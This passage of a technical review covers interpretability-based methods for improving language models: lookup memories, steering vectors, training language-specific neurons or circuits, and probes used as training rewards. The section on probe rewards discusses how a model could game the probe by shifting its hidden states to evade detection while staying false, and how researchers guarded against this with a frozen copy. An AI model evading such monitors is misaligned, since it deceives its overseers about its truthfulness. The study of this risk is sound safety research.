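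Accuracy rose from 59 to 96 percent on questions comparing unpractised facts, but only from 3 to 7 percent on questions chaining them, so the paper's headline figure of 95 to 100 percent doesn't apply to chaining such facts. Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis explains the difference. A model can look up both facts for a comparison in its lower layers, but chaining needs the second fact in the upper layers, and training on extra questions about other facts doesn't put it there.

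The gains were also modest when the facts came in full Wikipedia paragraphs. Some of the added facts were false. Abramov and colleagues report that even these could help the model learn to reason, but warn that they might distort its factual knowledge. The method did not require interpretability, because researchers can find the effect of the ratio by varying the training data and measuring accuracy.

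### A separate memory for facts

Another approach spares the early layers some of the work of recall. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced Engram, a large table that a transformer consults while it runs. It works in four steps:

1. At each token, take the last two and the last three tokens, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
2. Use a fixed formula to convert each sequence into row numbers, and join those rows of the table into one vector e.
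3. Compare e with the hidden state h to get a gate between 0 and 1: α = σ(norm(h) · norm(Ke) / √d).
4. Add αVe to the residual stream, after a small step that mixes in nearby tokens.

K and V are trained matrices, norm rescales a vector, d is the vector's length, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gate can suppress an entry that doesn't fit the context.

The researchers, from the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, compared two mixture-of-experts models, which contain many MLP networks and run only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same amount of computation per token and were trained on the same text. In one, a table with 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable networks in each layer.

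| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues explain this with an earlier Patchscopes experiment, in which a model needed about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". If a table supplies such names early, they argue, more layers are free for reasoning. The logit lens showed that predictions settled in earlier layers in the model with the table, and its hidden states at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one. These comparisons fit the explanation but don't prove that the freed layers caused the gains.

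When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. This shows that the model stores much of its factual knowledge in the table. A model can also store facts without one, since the model trained without a table scored nearly as well on TriviaQA.

Interpretability research helped prompt the design. Cheng and colleagues cite the Diana experiment as a reason for it, and one of them, Damai Dai, led the original work on knowledge neurons. But language models based on short word sequences are much older than transformers, and the team chose the details by measuring prediction loss. A single table worked best at layer 2 and when given 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive on a given token.

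Some released models also use lookup memories. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, and a Qwen model uses a variant. *NGM* (2026) describes several related designs and proposes one that needs no extra training because it builds its entries from the model's existing token vectors. Lookup memories may also make facts easier to correct. *EngramEdit* (2026) updates facts by changing only the table, although this is difficult because the rows correspond to word sequences rather than facts.

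The same property limits what a table can do for multi-step reasoning. *User as Engram* (2026) inserted pairs of linked facts into the memory of a small model, which then recalled 99.2 percent of the facts individually. The model answered two-hop questions correctly 90.6 percent of the time when they happened to end in the words that trigger the second fact, but only 12.9 percent of the time when it had to chain the facts. A question that requires chaining never names the entity that links the two facts, so the lookup has no words to match unless the model writes the name out first.

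## Steering and selective training

Steering and selective training both start from a trained model, whereas a looped layer or a lookup table usually has to be built in before training. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Selective training updates only the attention heads, neurons or layers that seem responsible for a task. Both methods depend on finding the right part of the model, so a good test is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen parts.

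### Adding a vector while the model runs

Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer more truthfully. The basic method has five steps:

1. Collect contrasting texts, such as the same questions with true and with false answers.
2. Run the model on them and store the activations at one place, such as the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the averages: v = average with true answers − average with false answers.
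4. Choose the layer and a strength α by trying several on spare examples.
5. While the model writes, replace each activation x at that layer with x + αv.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as their topics. It keeps every systematic difference, so if the true answers tend to be longer, v also encodes length. Researchers used a similar subtraction to make reasoning models backtrack more often.

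Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to reduce false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. A probe on the activations of LLaMA-7B was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers, so they hoped steering could make the answers reflect information already in the activations.

They steered individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 heads and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The best probe distinguished true from false answers 83.3 percent of the time, while many did no better than chance. They then changed each chosen head's output o to

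o′ = o + ασv

where v is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v, and α is 15. The added vector is the same at every token, so a developer can also store it permanently in the weights.

A fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The test for informativeness is needed because a model that always answered "I have no comment" would never say anything false. All methods in the table used the same 5 percent of the questions. The last column is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

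| Method | True answers | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6 percent | 30.5 percent |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 47.1 percent | 36.1 percent |
| Steering | 49.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 percent | 49.5 percent |
| Example answers and steering | 53.5 percent | 51.4 percent |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning but not as well as putting examples in the prompt. It had a larger effect on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, raising the combined score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. That test used half of the questions to find the directions and did not compare steering with putting examples in the prompt.

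The direction matters. In another set of tests on LLaMA-7B, steering in random directions gave a combined score of 31.2 percent, while using the difference of averages gave 42.3 percent. Steering all the heads gave only 35.4 percent, which suggests that the choice of heads matters too.

### Randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this choice on Alpaca by comparing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes to 16 random sets of 16 heads. With steering vectors computed as above, the heads chosen by probe accuracy did much better, and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

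But the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations. If a probe can't separate true from false answers at a head, the difference of averages there is mostly noise, so steering that head will fail even if a better vector exists. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and the edit had the form

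x′ = x + (a · o) Wb

Here x is the residual stream after the attention layer, o is the concatenated outputs of all the heads in that layer, and W is the matrix that maps o to the layer's output. Training determines the values of a and b, and b is zero except at the chosen heads.

With these edits, the located heads and many of the random sets did about as well as training the attention output matrices throughout the model. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five of them worked as well as training all the layers, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

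A trained edit can create a behaviour in a part of the model that previously had nothing to do with it, just as ROME can insert a fact at almost any layer of GPT-J. The result therefore counts against editable localization, but the located heads may still be where the model normally represents truth. They also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice tests, though Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either.

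The edit is also less local than it seems, because its strength, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer. An edit applied through a random head may therefore still use information from a head located by probing. Probing is still useful for finding heads where steering with simple averages works.

### Neurons for particular languages

Some neurons are active mainly on text in one language or a few. A common way to find them is language activation probability entropy. Let p(k) be the share of text in language k on which a neuron's activation is positive. Then

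P(k) = p(k) / Σ p and H = −Σ P(k) log P(k)

Both sums run over all the languages in the comparison. Suppose a neuron is active on 30 percent of Estonian text, 10 percent of Latvian text and no other text. Its shares P are 0.75 and 0.25, and its H is about 0.56. A neuron equally active in 12 languages has an H of about 2.48. Researchers discard neurons that are not often active in any language, then keep those with the lowest H.

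Researchers usually switch off language-specific neurons by setting their activations to zero, and can switch them on by fixing the activations at values typical of the target language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) cite work by Kojima and colleagues, who controlled the language a model wrote in by changing a small set of these neurons. When Mondal, Sen and colleagues zeroed a language's neurons, the model became worse at predicting text.

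They then asked whether the neurons could also help a model perform tasks in languages where it does less well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. During the test, they fixed the target language's neurons at different values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama:

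| Test and language | No change | Neurons at their average | Neurons at a high value | Neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

The few gains are small, and some of the losses are severe. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information about the task, and that fixing their values erases it. The results also depend on how the neurons are found. A second method picked largely different neurons, and fixing those at their average raised the Chinese score from 56 to 61.

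Training the neurons didn't help either. XNLI accuracy hardly changed, and training random neurons gave similar results. This was a weak test of selective training, because the training examples were in English and could teach the model little about Hindi or Urdu. The researchers also trained the attention layers, and that alone may have been enough for the model to learn the task.

More generally, controlling the output language may not improve understanding, because most language-specific neurons are in the upper layers, where they can influence which words the model writes after it has processed much of the question.

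### Training only the selected parts

Selective training scores each component by its importance to a task, then trains the highest-scoring ones and freezes the rest. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes many such scores, from the size of an activation to the effect of patching it. The usual alternative for saving computing resources is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA.

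Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, had more success with language-specific neurons. They trained on up to 100 million tokens of text in each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They updated only the weights into and out of each language's neurons, which make up 0.2 to 1 percent of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores were:

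| What training changed | Tasks in the 12 languages | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| The whole model | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| LoRA on the MLP layers | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| Random neurons, same number | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language-specific neurons | 33.0 | 63.0 |

The large lead over training the whole model is weak evidence that locating neurons helps, because training the whole model left it far worse than before. The comparison with random neurons is more useful, and it shows that choosing the right neurons mainly prevented damage. For translation, training random neurons worked almost as well as training located ones. Most of the difference comes from reading comprehension and topic classification, where scores fell after training random neurons but not after training located ones.

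The random neurons also came evenly from all layers, whereas the located ones were mostly in the upper layers. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers would have shown whether the neurons themselves mattered or only their depth. The benefits varied by language too. In Llama, the largest gain was 8.8 points, but the Georgian score fell by 1.1.

For mathematics, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, located both the components and the word at which a solution goes wrong:

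1. Generate a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.
2. Give the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution and let it finish each time. The word that flips the final answer is the pivotal one. In one example, the solution correctly noted that "6 girls were absent, but" and went wrong when the next word was "no" instead of "the".
3. Find the heads and neurons that favour the better word most when their outputs are doubled.
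4. Train only these components to prefer the better word.

The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. The results in the two middle columns come from training on the same examples.

| Model | No change | Selected components | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
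| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |

The method changed at most 1.59 percent of the components, but training all of them worked about as well, so the gains came mostly from finding the pivotal words. LoRA did better on two of the four models, but it was trained on ordinary solutions instead of pivotal words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting components. LoRA also looks like a weak baseline for OLMo 2 7B, because five of the eight learning rates tried made that model worse. Prakash and colleagues did not test training randomly chosen components.

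*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and using circuits, makes that comparison on a different task, answering yes-or-no questions. It selected the most important 30 percent of weights in Llama 3.2 3B. Across 16 comparisons covering several selection methods and models, accuracy was on average 0.001 lower than with random selection, which is essentially no difference.

Choosing whole layers to train has given better results. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) trained a small Llama model on mathematics and found that training even randomly chosen layers preserved other abilities better than applying LoRA to every layer. Choosing layers by a similarity score gave better averages for both mathematics and other abilities. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) chose 12 of a model's 36 layers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was about 12.3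 with the chosen layers and 16.4 with random ones, but training all 36 layers brought it down to 5.75.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that LoRA on the MLP layers always memorised facts better than LoRA on the attention layers. This fits the role of MLP layers in recalling facts. However, MLP matrices are usually larger, so LoRA of the same rank adds more trainable weights there.

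### Components that change during training

One reason why selection helps so little may be that researchers locate components before training, and training then changes which ones matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning. They measured how far a circuit had moved by

distance = Σ |I(before) − I(after)|

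where I is the causal effect of one connection between components, and the sum runs over all connections. Circuits moved considerably even for tasks that the models already did well. Attention components changed much more than MLP components, so locating components in advance should work better for factual knowledge than for skills that depend on attention.

Other evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues found that some attention heads become important only after reasoning training. They contrast this with earlier work in which training a model to track objects mainly strengthened an existing mechanism.

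A follow-up by some of the same researchers tries to predict which components will matter. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, first train the model very briefly, on 1 percent of the data at 1 percent of the normal learning rate. This gives a small change in the weights, Δ. They then estimate a component's future effect as

E(after) ≈ E(before) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)] · KΔ

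where θ stands for the current weights, S measures how quickly the component's effect changes with the weights, and K sets how far to extrapolate. They average over ten values of K. In their tests on Mistral-7B, this guided training better than existing ways of locating components. It should work less well when training soon departs from its initial direction.

### Probes as a training signal

A probe can also help decide what a model should learn, without restricting which weights change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this idea to make Gemma 3 12B invent fewer facts. Checking every claim in a long answer with a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate the checker:

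1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labels each factual claim as supported or not.
2. One probe learns to find the claims in Gemma's hidden states, and another learns to predict which ones are invented.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides in a separate prompt whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning rewards Gemma for high scores, provided the text is also readable and relevant.

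The full system reduced invented claims by 58 percent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer such claims on its own. Corrections inserted while Gemma was still writing accounted for the other 48, 13 from the corrections themselves and 35 from making the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma reduced invented claims by roughly 31 percent, so training helped, but much of the benefit came from using the probes while the model wrote.

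Without inserted corrections, Gemma made almost as many factual claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it did not simply become more cautious. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. But Gemini also judged the final results, so the evaluation may share errors with the training labels.

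The main risk is that the model learns to score well on the probe without becoming more truthful. If the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, the model can get a higher reward by changing those states while its text stays just as false. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so only a change in the text could change the reward. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the frozen copy's, so there was no sign that the model had learned to avoid detection by them.

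Despite this protection, the model can still find false statements that the probe wrongly scores as good. Prasad and colleagues' main run lasted only 360 steps, and they acknowledge that longer training might lead to evasion.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen model in the same way to train a model that writes practice tasks. It also describes how a probe can be accurate on test examples but give nearly the same score to every task the model currently writes, which leaves almost no signal for training.

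### Gains and side effects

The methods differ in how much they improve on a simpler alternative and in what they do to the rest of the model:

| Method | Simpler alternative | Gain over the alternative | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering LLaMA-7B for truthfulness | Example answers in the prompt | 6 points worse alone, 2 points better combined | Prediction loss on web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48 |
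| Training language-specific neurons | Random neurons | 3 points | General abilities stayed the same, but fell 4 points with random neurons |
| Training selected mathematics components | All components, same examples | Between −1.2 and +0.6 points | At most 2 points on other benchmarks |
| Rewards from probes, with corrections | Corrections without training | 58 instead of about 31 percent fewer invented claims | MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and other benchmarks moved by at most 1 point |

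Of these methods, steering most clearly reduces fluency. In Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, it raised prediction loss from 2.63 to 3.36. The method of Li and colleagues adds the same vector whether or not an answer needs correcting, and strengthening the vector produces more replies of "I have no comment". In rare cases, inserting repeated or severe corrections while Gemma was writing made its text break down.

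Selective training disrupts a model less than training all its weights, but often simply because it changes fewer of them. In the *CircuitKIT* experiment, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.05 before training. It rose to between 14.2 and 22.0 after training all the weights, but only to between 12.0 and 14.1 with circuit-based selection and between 11.7 and 13.9 with random selection. The choice of weights therefore made little difference to the model's fluency in that experiment.
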